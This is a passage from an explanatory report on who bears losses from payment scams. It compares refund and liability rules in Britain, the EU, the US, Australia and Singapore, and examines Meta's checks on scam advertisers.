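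Closed and frozen accounts can do more harm. The receiving firm now pays half of each refund, so it has more reason to shut out anyone who looks like a money mule, a person whose account scammers use to move money. Frontier heard about a woman who could barely leave home, relied on online banking and suffered when a bank froze her account. It concluded that the risk of customers losing access was limited, largely because several big banks said they hadn't changed their procedures. Customers with short financial histories, such as recent immigrants, are easy to mistake for mules, and the evaluation doesn't include a count of those that firms turned away.

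### What it costs small firms

The total that firms pay in refunds hardly changed, because higher refund rates offset lower losses, but the cost shifted between firms. One pays £18 million a year more than before and another £14 million less. The change was under 0.5% of revenue for most firms, but three had increases of more than 1%, including one of 2.6%. Frontier estimates that a cost of that size would cut a typical bank's return on equity from 12.5% to 11.7%.

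Small firms also have fixed costs that they can't spread over millions of customers. Claims arrive by email or through one of two industry platforms because there is no single system for handling them. Staff have to chase other firms for their half of the repayment. Several small firms said they had taken people off other fraud work.

The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence of firms leaving the market. Frontier mentions one, the fintech company Tred, which closed its payments business in early 2025 and named the rule as a key reason. Insolvencies among payment firms have stayed stable, so Tred looks like an exception so far. Some firms say investors now ask about scam liability, but Frontier found no clear effect on investment.

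Larger firms told Frontier that they absorb the cost in their prices or spread it across their customers. Refunds cost about £250 million a year, and running the system and preventing fraud costs another £50 million, for a total of roughly £5.50 per British adult. In effect, every customer pays a small compulsory premium, including those who would never fall for a scam. That is a cheap way to protect people who can't check for themselves whether they are being scammed, as long as firms keep working to reduce the losses.

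### Paying for scams that start elsewhere

Banks object most strongly to paying for scams that start on other companies' services. In the regulator's 2024 figures, which cover the 14 largest banking groups, 69% of APP scams and 30% of the losses originated on online platforms. Phone calls and texts accounted for another 12% of scams and 31% of losses. Neither the platforms nor the phone companies contribute to refunds.

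If whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should pay for it, banks have a good argument that platforms should pay for fake-seller scams. A platform that removes one false advertisement protects everyone who would have seen it. A bank sees only ordinary £80 transfers to a named person, and one firm described prevention for small purchases as "almost non-existent". The argument is weaker for large transfers, where the bank can notice that a customer is suddenly sending away most of their savings. It is weakest for the receiving firm, which opened the scammer's account and can see stolen money arriving from several victims.

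Making the receiving firm pay was therefore the best-targeted part of the rule. Of the 19 firms with comparable data, 17 received less scam money relative to their size after the rule took effect, even though the scams still started on the same platforms. Britain could also ask platforms to share the cost, as other countries have begun to do. The regulator plans to publish new figures by the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use, but its powers cover payment systems, so it can't make those platforms pay.

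## Proving negligence: refund rules in the European Union and the United States

A British bank that wants to refuse a scam refund because the customer was careless has to prove gross negligence. This costs money, because somebody has to work out, weeks or months after the scam, what the fake page looked like, which device sent the payment and what the customer knew at the time. The party with the burden of proof pays for this verification, because it loses if the evidence is missing or unclear. For small sums, it matters even more who has to go to court to get the money.

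Refunds under European and American rules do not depend on whether the scammer used AI, and none of the cases below is known to involve it. AI affects refunds mainly by making fakes more convincing, which makes it harder to call the victim careless.

### A €700 payment in Poland

A woman in Poland was selling something on an online platform when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. The scammer used them to transfer about €700 out of her account. She told the bank the next day, but it refused to refund her, arguing that she had been grossly negligent in failing to protect her login details.

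She sued the bank, PKO BP, and in February 2025 a district court in Koszalin asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether a bank that suspects gross negligence can hold back the refund (*Case C-70/25, Tukowiecka*, 2025). Tukowiecka is an invented name.

A bank can't withhold a refund for an unauthorised payment because it believes the customer was grossly negligent, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 15 October in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026). The EU's 2015 payments directive requires a bank to refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. After refunding the money, the bank may try to recover it from the customer, but it has to prove gross negligence. The judges reasoned that customers would otherwise have to bring the lawsuit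 themselves, "with the costs and inconvenience that this may entail".

Even before the ruling, a customer in court could make the bank prove gross negligence. But to get to court, she had to find a lawyer, pay fees and wait, all without the €700. Now the bank has to decide whether the case is worth a lawsuit.

Suppose suing or defending a case costs the customer €400, including her time, and costs the bank €250 because it handles many similar cases. Suppose also that courts find gross negligence in 30% of them. The customer sues only if 0.7 × the loss exceeds €400, so for losses above about €570. The bank sues only if 0.3 × the loss exceeds €250, so above about €830. (These figures are illustrations, and they leave out any costs that the loser must pay the winner.)

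| Loss | Customer's average result if she has to sue | Customer's average result if the bank has to sue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €400 | €0, because suing isn't worthwhile | €400, because the bank doesn't sue |
| €700 | €90 | €700 |
| €5,000 | €3,100 | €3,100, and she has the money while the case runs |

The ruling matters most for small losses, because whoever has to sue over one usually gives up. For large losses, it mainly changes who has to wait for the money, which helps customers who need it for rent but not those with savings. One drawback is that grossly careless customers will also keep small refunds, which other customers will pay for through their fees.

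Banks may respond by looking harder for signs that the customer took part in the fraud. *Refund First, Argue Later*, a commentary that Chambers and Partners published before the judgment, advised them to document such suspicions rigorously and to keep evidence for recovering the money later. The duty to report a suspicion to the authorities should discourage weak accusations. The customer's protection also depends on how banks are allowed to recover refunds. If a bank could simply debit her account again after deciding that she had been negligent, she would be without the money again.

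Customers still have to watch their accounts. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025) concerned daily withdrawals from a man's gold deposit account at a company called Veracash between March and May 2017. The court held that customers who know about an unauthorised payment and delay reporting it, deliberately or through gross negligence, lose the right to a refund, even if they report it within the 13-month time limit.

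The October ruling doesn't help people who make the payment themselves. The Polish seller gave away her login details, but the scammer ordered the transfer, so she hadn't authorised it. If the fake buyer had instead persuaded her to send the €700 herself as a "delivery deposit", the directive's refund duty wouldn't have applied.

### What the new EU regulation changes

The EU has agreed on a replacement for the 2015 directive, the Payment Services Regulation, but it isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so banks won't have to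 follow it before autumn 2028.

The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) would undo part of the October ruling. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund of an unauthorised payment if it explained its reasons in writing. It would then have 15 business days to pay, or to justify a refusal and name the bodies that can hear a complaint. The Polish seller's bank could therefore refuse again, and she would again have to contest the refusal.

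The regulation makes a refusal harder to defend. The bank can't rely only on a correct password or an approval from the right phone. It has to ask the customer what happened and consider her answer. Her failure to reply doesn't by itself count as proof against her, and the bank can't expect information that someone in her position wouldn't have.

Whether this makes up for losing the automatic refund depends on the complaints bodies. If a complaint takes two hours and the customer's time is worth €15 an hour, complaining uses €30 of time. With a 70% chance of success, it is worthwhile for any loss above about €43. A free complaints body would give customers most of what the court gave them, but only if it were quick and its decisions bound the bank.

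The regulation gives consumers a new right to a full refund of an authorised payment if a scammer pretended to be their bank, used channels that appear to belong to the bank, such as its phone number or email address, and manipulated them into paying. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, describes the original proposal as the first EU liability rule of this kind. The consumer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the scam to the police, which may require going to a police station. The 15 business days start only when the bank has the police report. The bank can refuse the refund if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

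Unlike the British rule, this one has no £100 excess and no £85,000 cap, but it covers far fewer scams. The Portugal Brief notes that it excludes scammers who pose as a relative, a police officer, a courier or an investment adviser. It may also exclude callers who claim to be from the bank but use an unrelated number. Families would therefore bear the losses from the most obvious use of voice cloning against them. The woman in Leeds who sent £6,000 after hearing her son's cloned voice, for example, would get no refund under this rule.

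Some of those victims might have another way to get a refund. Banks will have to monitor payments for unusual behaviour, and the receiving bank has to do so before it releases the money. If a bank fails to monitor a payment that resulted from fraud, the customer should get a full refund, and a receiving bank at fault has to reimburse the sending bank. In principle, this covers every kind of deception. But victims can't see the monitoring records, so proving the failure could take an expert, and a bank that monitored the payment and wrongly let it through may have met its duty.

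Other parts of the regulation make scams harder to carry out. Banks must wait four hours before applying a higher spending limit that a customer set remotely, or before enabling a payment app activated remotely on a phone. A scammer with stolen login details would also have to wait, while the bank notified the customer through separate channels. Customers can shorten or switch off the delay, but that change is also delayed. The check that compares the payee's name with the account will extend to all bank transfers 27 months after the regulation enters into force.

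### When a platform must repay a bank

British banks complain that platforms contribute nothing to refunds. In the EU, a platform is normally not liable for what its users post unless it knows, or should have realised, that something is illegal and fails to remove it quickly. Under the new EU text, when a platform loses this protection, banks should be able to recover from it the refunds they made for the resulting payments.

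Suppose a fake advertisement for a bank appears on a social network on Monday. The bank discovers it on Tuesday and notifies the platform, as the regulation requires. The platform leaves it up, and the following week a customer clicks on it, enters her login details on a fake page and loses €3,000 to a thief. The bank refunds her and can claim the money from the platform in a national court. But if she had clicked on Monday, the bank would probably have had to cover the loss itself, because nobody had yet told the platform about the advertisement.

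The bank has to prove when the platform knew about the advertisement and that the advertisement led to this payment. The bank can carry this burden better than the customer, since it keeps records of its notices and can use the same evidence for every victim of the advertisement. Recovering €3,000 still takes a lot of work, so banks may pursue only advertisements that deceived many people.

The bigger limit is that a bank can recover only what it has refunded under the regulation. Someone who sees an advertisement for a fake investment and sends €20,000 will usually have no claim against the bank, so the bank has nothing to recover. These are the most expensive scams, at least in the American complaint data. The provision is also in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law, and it leaves claims against phone companies to national law. Mondaq's *PSR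 Council Stance* explains that the Council's 2025 draft cut back the much heavier duties Parliament had wanted for platforms and phone companies.

The text relies more on prevention for investment scams. The largest platforms and search engines will have to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for an authorisation number or similar evidence, and reject advertisers who don't supply it. They must make their best efforts to check this evidence against official registers, if automated tools can do so proportionately. The advertiser alone is responsible for the accuracy of the evidence. A scammer who copies a real firm's number might therefore pass, unless the platform also checks that the advertiser belongs to that firm. Phone and internet companies must try to detect and stop impersonation, including faked caller numbers.

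### In America, it matters who made the transfer

The American rules come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing regulation, Regulation E. The law defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates, without authority and without benefit to the consumer. A customer who reports such a transfer promptly loses at most $50. The cap rises to $500 for slower reports, and a customer who reports very late can lose more. *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, an essay in Bits about Money, describes the $50 as a kind of deductible that Congress kept to limit moral hazard.

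For unauthorised transfers, US law protects customers better than EU law in one respect. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer's negligence can't make them liable for more than the caps, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. The bank also has the burden of showing that the customer authorised the transfer. It normally has ten business days to investigate and can take longer only if it provisionally credits the account, which resembles the European court's rule of refunding first.

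These rules generally don't help people who make the payment themselves. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thinks the current regulations probably don't protect them, though some senators have argued that regulators could classify such payments as unauthorised or as an "error". Customers tricked into sending money therefore usually can't get it back, unlike those tricked into reading out a security code.

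| What happened | EU today | EU under the new regulation | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief uses stolen login details | Refund by the next business day, and the bank may sue later | The same, but the bank can refuse if it suspects gross negligence | Refund of all but $50 if reported promptly |
| A caller using the bank's own number persuades the customer to pay | Generally no refund | Full refund, barring fraud or gross negligence | Generally no refund |
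| A caller with a relative's cloned voice persuades the customer to pay | Generally no refund | Refund only if a bank failed to monitor the payment | Generally no refund |
| The customer hands cash to a courier | No refund | No refund | No refund |

A right to a refund is also worth little if the bank investigates badly. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, ordered Block, the owner of Cash App, to pay $175 million. It found that Block had failed to investigate unauthorised transactions properly (Rust, 2026, *Statement for the Record*, Consumer Federation of America). Most customers can't check whether an investigation was done properly, so they rely on a regulator to do it.

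The CFPB has been less active since. In December 2024 it sued the operator of the payment service Zelle and three large banks over an estimated $870 million in customer losses, but it dropped the case three months later. New York's attorney general has pursued the industry instead, alleging that banks do too little about fraud on Zelle, as Vigna (2026) describes in *$1 billion may just become the cost of online banking*.

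### Wire transfers and the Citibank case

On 30 November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Singleton's *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, about a recent case under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The case raises the question of whether a bank must cover the loss when a scammer tricks a customer into giving them access to an account, even if the bank did nothing wrong.

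New York's lawsuit against Citibank raises the same question for wire transfers, which can move large sums. According to the CFPB's *Banks' responsibility for scams*, the state says Citibank responded inadequately when customers promptly reported that scammers had used their online accounts to wire money away. Banks had long assumed the Act didn't apply to wires and relied on state commercial law, under which a bank that follows a commercially reasonable security procedure generally isn't liable for a fraudulent wire.

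In early 2025 a federal district court disagreed. According to Dickinson Bradshaw's *Banks May Be Liable for Fraudulent Consumer Wire Transfers* (2025), the court reasoned that people had thought the Act didn't protect consumers who sent wires because few consumers sent them, but now anyone can send one from a phone. A bank could therefore be liable even if it had followed state law. The decision came early in the case, and Katten's *Consumer Wire Transfers Are Subject to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* notes that it doesn't bind other courts and departs from decades of earlier rulings.

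State law and the Act differ mostly in what must be proved. Under state law, the dispute is over whether the bank's security was good enough, which involves technical evidence that the bank controls. Under the Act, the main question is whether the customer authorised the wire, which a retired person can answer without hiring a security expert.

### Jeffrey Maas and PNC Bank

Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old customer of PNC Bank, lost $390,000 to a scam that involved gold coins and a fake bill for Norton antivirus software. PNC says it had no obligation to step in. Place (2026) reports in *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* that a state judge has allowed Maas's lawsuit to go forward, a ruling that does not decide whether PNC is liable.

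Maas had to sue, and he has to persuade a court that the bank owed him a duty and failed in it. The Polish seller no longer has to do either. If the case costs Maas $60,000, it is worth bringing if he has a better than 15% chance of getting all his money back. A case of that size may also interest lawyers who work for a share of the winnings. Someone who lost $500, the median in Gallup's survey, could have the same argument against a bank and never find a lawyer to take the case.

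The British and EU rules might not have helped him. If he bought real coins from a genuine dealer and then handed them to the scammer, as victims of gold scams often do, Britain's rule wouldn't apply, because his bank payment went to an honest business. The new EU refund would apply only if the scammers had posed as his bank. For losses like his, the best protection is probably a bank employee who notices that a 76-year-old customer is spending several hundred thousand dollars in an unusual way and delays the payment.

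### Should a bank pay when it did nothing wrong?

The Cato Institute's basic objection is that consumer protection law should protect people from bad actors, and a bank that carried out its customer's instructions isn't one. Cato argues that making the bank pay punishes the wrong party and spares the others responsibility. Singleton (2026), in *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams*, wants banks, phone companies, social media platforms and the police to coordinate, and warns against "scapegoating banks" that aren't at fault.

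The economic version of this argument is stronger. If banks are liable only when they are careless, a bank can avoid liability by making every check that is worth its cost. Customers whose banks took proper care bear their own losses, so they have a reason to be careful too. Liability without fault would make banks pay for scams they couldn't reasonably have stopped. That wouldn't make those scams rarer, and it would weaken customers' incentive to call back before sending money, when sometimes only the customer can make the decisive check.

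Critics also expect the rule to hurt the people it is meant to help. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity (2025), a free-market group, predicts higher prices and less access to accounts. Tamny (2024), in *Elizabeth Warren's Payment Scams Act Will Subsidize the Scammers*, compares mandatory refunds to a price control. Tamny argues that a bank that can't charge risky customers more will stop serving them, leaving them outside the banking system, where they are easier to rob. In *Saddling Banks With P2P Scams Screams Non Sequitur* (2024), Tamny adds that scams will grow if someone else always covers the victims' losses.

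Consumer groups use the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* cites the traditional principle that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. The group accepts that extremely careful customers can protect themselves but doubts that ordinary care is enough. In *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025), the National Consumer Law Center asks Congress to shield from liability people who were "defrauded into initiating a transfer."

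A practical weakness of the economic argument for fault rules is that somebody has to prove the fault. A careless bank escapes liability if its customers can't afford to show that it was careless. They can't afford to for a $500 loss, so a fault rule gives the bank almost no incentive to prevent small scams. Refunding customers without proof of fault avoids the cost of proving it, and the bank can still decide which checks are worth making. The bank will pay for some scams it couldn't have stopped, but it can spread that cost across all its customers, as Britain's banks do.

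The warnings about access and carelessness are harder to dismiss. Britain has seen little evidence for them so far, but its data are too thin to rule them out. A reasonable compromise might divide losses according to who could have seen the danger. Banks could be liable without fault for transfers that are plainly out of character, such as a pensioner's life savings going to a new account. A customer who skipped an obvious check could bear part of a smaller loss. But this rule would create new facts to prove, and people who can afford to go to court would dispute what counts as "plainly out of character".

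### Bills in Congress

Congress hasn't changed the rule. In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats introduced the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, which would have made banks refund people tricked into paying, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objected that banks already have to monitor suspicious payments and that the bill would make them and their customers pay for criminals' acts. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

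*GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee declined to make banks cover losses from authorised scams. It instead backed letting banks wait longer before customers can spend money paid into their accounts. The delay gives banks more time to catch a bad deposit, but it hurts customers who need their money the same day. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and supporters of mandatory refunds will have to start again.

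## Making platforms check advertisers: Meta, Australia and Singapore

A bank first sees a scam when the victim pays. If the scam began with an advertisement, a platform has already taken money from the scammer and could have asked who the advertiser was.

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, tested how hard it is to advertise an obvious scam on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. He built a flimsy website, paid agencies up to $30 per advertising account and told them the ads would break Meta's rules. The ads asked viewers if they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Within four days they drew well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who was up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who inquired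 that it was a test. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the story and the rest of the investigation.

Meta's software offered to improve the ads with AI. It produced ten new versions, including some with AI-generated people, and suggested the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

### Where a platform could check

| Step | What happens on Meta's platforms | What the platform could check |
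| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening an account | The advertiser gives a name, a birthdate and an email address or phone number | Identity document and address |
| Buying through an agency | The agency rents out an account it controls | Who the agency's customer is |
| Submitting the ad | Software reviews it, in Horwitz's case within about 20 minutes | Financial licence, claims, linked website |
| Bidding for space | Software estimates the odds of fraud and charges likely scammers more | Whether to sell them the space at all |
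| Showing the ad | People who click on scam ads tend to see more of them | Complaints, or a sudden change in the advertiser's contact details |
| After a ban | The scammer opens a new account | Whether the same person is back |

Checking an advertiser's identity, like calling back on a known number, doesn't depend on how convincing the deception looks. Generative AI can still weaken the check, though. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertisers found that they used AI to make fake documents in case Meta asked for some. A platform therefore has to compare documents with an official register, not just look at a photograph of them.

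Ofcom, the British communications regulator, distinguishes platforms' own centralised systems for selling ads from the open market, a decentralised chain of companies that buy and sell advertising space. A platform that fills its space from the open market may have to rely on checks by others in the chain.

### What Reuters found at Meta

Reuters based its investigation on internal Meta documents from 2021 to 2025. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud.

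| What the documents contain | Meta's reply |
| --- | --- |
| A projection that 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and the true figure was lower, but Stone didn't give one |
| An estimate that users see 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, worth about $7 billion a year | User reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months |
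| A rule to ban advertisers only when software is at least 95% certain of fraud | Charging suspects more cut scam reports, and slightly cut revenue, in tests |
| A limit on how much revenue the team vetting suspect advertisers could cost the company in early 2025: 0.15%, or about $135 million | The figure came from a projection and was not a hard limit |
| An estimate that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue | Verification is "not a silver bullet", and 70% of revenue already comes from advertisers Meta considers verified |
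| A quote of at least $20 per advertiser from a company that verifies advertisers for Google | Meta turned the company down because its process took too long |

The 10.1% figure covers ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams, and Meta says it also includes many legitimate ads. The $7 billion figure is a better guide to scam income, though it covers only ads that show clear signs of fraud. Neither figure separates ads made with AI from the rest.

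The 95% rule implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let p be the chance that an advertiser is a fraud, H the harm a fraudulent advertiser does, and B the harm of banning an honest one. A ban does more good than harm when p × H > (1 − p) × B, so a 95% threshold is right only if B is 19 times H. That ratio is strange if H includes victims' losses, since a single fake investment ad can cost somebody their savings. It makes more sense for the platform, which loses a paying customer when it wrongly bans an advertiser, while other people bear most of H. Charging suspected advertisers higher prices softens the rule a little, but it also means Meta earns more from each scam ad that still runs.

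Verification would cost Meta mainly in lost sales. Its 2024 revenue was $164.5 billion, so a 4.8% loss would be $7.9 billion, about four times the cost of the checks. Society loses when an honest shop gives up advertising because the form is too much trouble, but not when a scammer stops buying ads, and the published figures don't show how the $7.9 billion divides between the two.

Google has been phasing in verification since 2020 and says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. An internal Meta review in April 2025 studied online communities where scammers discuss their trade and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Meta's staff thought they could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks.

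### One check or 20,000

Suppose a platform skips the $20 check on an advertiser like Horwitz's fictional investment firm. If 20,000 people each spend five seconds deciding whether to believe the ad, that takes about 28 hours, worth $417 at $15 an hour. If 100 of them click and spend ten minutes looking into the offer, that adds $250. The total is about $667, or 33 times the price of the check. Viewers also have less information than the platform could get, since they can't require the advertiser to show a passport.

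Meta's tests, described below, found that verification cut scam ads by up to 29%. If each scam advertiser wastes $667 of viewers' time and takes $500 from one victim, checking a scammer is worth 0.29 × $1,167 = $338, and checking an honest advertiser is worth nothing. Verification therefore pays for itself if more than about one advertiser in 17 is a scammer. The share is probably lower among established advertisers. But in 2022, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, so verifying newcomers is very likely worthwhile.

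The same comparison can be made across all of Meta's scam ads, which bring in $7 billion a year from 15 billion showings a day, or 0.13 cents each. At $15 an hour, a second of a viewer's attention is worth 0.42 cents. Many viewers earn far less than that, but a second of their attention is still worth more than Meta earns from the showing if their time is worth over $4.60 an hour. This doesn't count the money people lose to the scams.

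Platforms don't bear the loss when scam ads waste viewers' time, and scammers pay them to run those ads. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company checks too little when it bears only part of the harm. The model understates a platform's incentive to check too little, because the platform also earns money from the scammers.

### What happened in Taiwan

After a sharp rise in fake investment ads, Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time. In 2024 the regulators extended the rule to all advertisers and threatened to fine platforms $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would cost less than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

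According to the Reuters story reprinted in Carrier Management (2025), Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it, which include Taiwan and Singapore. In the same story, Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation ads by 94% over the past year. The ministry's figures cover only those two kinds of ad and a longer period, during which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and opened a portal for citizens' reports. The 29% is therefore the better estimate of what verification achieves alone. None of these figures measures how much money victims lost.

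Some of the harm Taiwan avoided moved to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often elsewhere. Staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move too. Meta recovered much of the lost income this way. Its system didn't allow Horwitz's test ads in Taiwan or Singapore but accepted them for an audience of 20,000 people in other places.

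Other governments have struggled to see what was happening on Meta's platforms. Regulators in Japan judged Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads. Meta's staff worked out which search terms the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone said this wasn't misleading because the ads also disappeared from the platforms. But a regulator who then searches for the same words will see fewer scam ads than users do. Japan didn't require verification, and Meta added the tactic to a "playbook" for other countries.

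Liability might give Meta a stronger financial reason to verify advertisers than regulators' searches do. Meta's staff estimated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. If losses fell by the same 29% as scam ads, verification would save Meta up to $2.7 billion, which is more than the $2 billion staff thought verification would cost worldwide but not enough to cover the lost sales as well. The EU's new payments regulation will let banks claim some refunds from platforms, but only in the narrow cases described earlier.

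### Where British scams begin

Many British scams start on platforms, but advertiser checks would reach only part of the losses. The most detailed figures, in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024), cover 2023. Scammers used Meta's platforms in 54% of cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Reuters reported this as 54% of losses, but Meta's share of losses was 18%, or about £62 million of £341 million. The average scam that began on a Meta platform cost about a fifth as much as one that began elsewhere.

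Much of this was shopping fraud. Facebook accounted for 44% of fake-purchase cases, Facebook Marketplace for another 11% and Instagram for 8%. Investment scams made up only 6% of cases but 24% of losses. Meta's platforms were the starting point for just 14% of the money lost to investment scams, compared with 23% for phone and text companies and 12% for family and friends.

The split was similar in 2025. PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* reports the banks' figures:

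| Where the scam began | Share of cases | Share of losses | Average loss per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online | 66% | 32% | About £1,100 |
| Phone and text | 17% | 28% | About £3,800 |
| Elsewhere | 17% | 40% | About £5,500 |

These figures don't name platforms. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules the promised report on platforms, covering 2024 and 2025, for December 2026, but it hadn't been published by early that month. The regulator also plans to consult on collecting the data every year.

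The consumer group Which? has more recent but rougher evidence from a survey of 1,501 adults who had been defrauded in the past two years, including by card theft. Among those who had made the payment themselves, 28% named Facebook, 17% WhatsApp and 10% Instagram, according to Cavaglieri's *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms*. Meta replied that scammers are determined criminals and that it fights them on and off its platforms.

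The British figures mix paid ads with free posts, Marketplace listings and messages. Ofcom estimates that ads alone cause losses of more than £200 million a year and says 51% of adults have come across ads that might be fraudulent. Its draft code, published in July 2026, would make it harder for scammers to open advertising accounts, keep banned advertisers out and tighten checks on financial ads. Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* reports that companies would also have to test their AI tools for weaknesses that criminals could exploit, which might cover software that writes better scam ads. The government backed the proposals on 1 December, but they aren't in force. In the United States, the FTC is at an earlier stage, having asked in September whether it should require advertising platforms to combat fake ads (MediaPost, *FTC Considers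 Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026).

### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia went further in 2025 with a law that puts banks, phone companies and digital platforms under a single scheme, which will require them to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. Under draft rules described in the Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026), the scheme would cover only platforms that have at least 200,000 average monthly users in Australia and belong to a group with global revenue of more than $1 billion.

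The draft codes would require platforms to verify new users and advertisers, and to verify them again if their identity or contact details change, which can be a sign that someone has taken over the account. Platforms would also have to check the licences of financial advertisers and review ads before publishing them. Banks would have to identify risky payments and act before the money leaves. For phone companies, the drafts focus on services that can hide scam traffic, such as bulk texts and Australian numbers used from overseas.

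Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Regulators can already punish some failures under older laws. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports a penalty of A$35 million against a retail bank for failings in scam prevention.

Most of the scheme hasn't started.

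| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 23 May 2026 | The three sectors officially come under the law |
| 1 September 2026 | Companies must belong to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free dispute service |
| 31 March 2027 | Most duties begin |
| By the end of 2027 | The remaining duties begin, including sharing information about scams with the competition regulator |

The dates after May come from ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide by the regulator responsible for the banks. The government is still writing the codes, so the details could change.

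From March 2027, a victim will have three routes to compensation. The victim first complains to a company involved, which must state whether it met its duties. If there are several companies, the draft code requires them to work on the complaint together. A victim who isn't satisfied can go to AFCA, and can also sue for damages. In September, AFCA and the telecommunications ombudsman signed an agreement on complaints that involve more than one sector (Libatique, 2026, *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*). Without such an agreement, a victim of a fake ad, a phone call and a bank transfer might spend months finding out whom to complain to.

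The Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026) proposes automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, partly because investigating them costs so much. That is roughly US$2,000, four times the median loss in Gallup's American survey, so most victims might never have to show that a company failed. Britain's £100 excess, by contrast, leaves the smallest losses with the victim. The drawback of the Australian proposal is that someone who loses A$2,900 would get everything back, while someone who loses A$3,100 might get nothing. The Treasury is also asking whether companies should be able to deduct an excess, which would weaken the proposal for the people it helps most.

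### Singapore's order of payers

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, covers phishing. It applies when a scammer posing as a real organisation gets someone to enter their login details on a fake website or app, and then uses them to take money. It sets out who pays:

1. The bank bears the whole loss if it failed in any of its duties. These include a 12-hour wait after someone activates a security token on a new device, immediate alerts about payments and risky changes, a hotline and a "kill switch" that customers can use at any hour, and monitoring for accounts that someone is rapidly emptying.
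2. If the bank met its duties, the phone company bears the loss if it failed in its own. It must accept texts that display a sender's name only from authorised distributors, and filter out texts with known phishing links.
3. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

The bank comes first because it holds the customer's money. The duties are narrow and specific, so they are easy to check. A bank's records will show whether it imposed the 12-hour wait, whereas lawyers can argue for months over whether a customer was grossly negligent. But the bank and the phone company investigate their own conduct, so the customer has to trust their records or take the dispute to an outside body.

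This order of payers leaves out digital platforms, and it doesn't cover payments that victims make themselves. Singapore deals with platforms through separate orders under a criminal law on online harms, which can reduce the number of scams but don't compensate victims. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to act against accounts and ads impersonating government office-holders, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. Reuters lists Singapore among the few places that require advertiser verification, and in December 2025 the home affairs ministry said it would widen the existing measures, some of which require facial recognition. The ministry also asked Meta for a formal explanation of what Reuters had found.

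Gaps in Meta's own rules were part of the problem. In autumn 2024, Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, including fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. They wrote that the other 77% violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### The same loss in both countries

Suppose a woman gets a text that seems to come from her bank. She enters her details on a fake website, and a thief transfers $10,000 (in local currency) out of her account within the hour.

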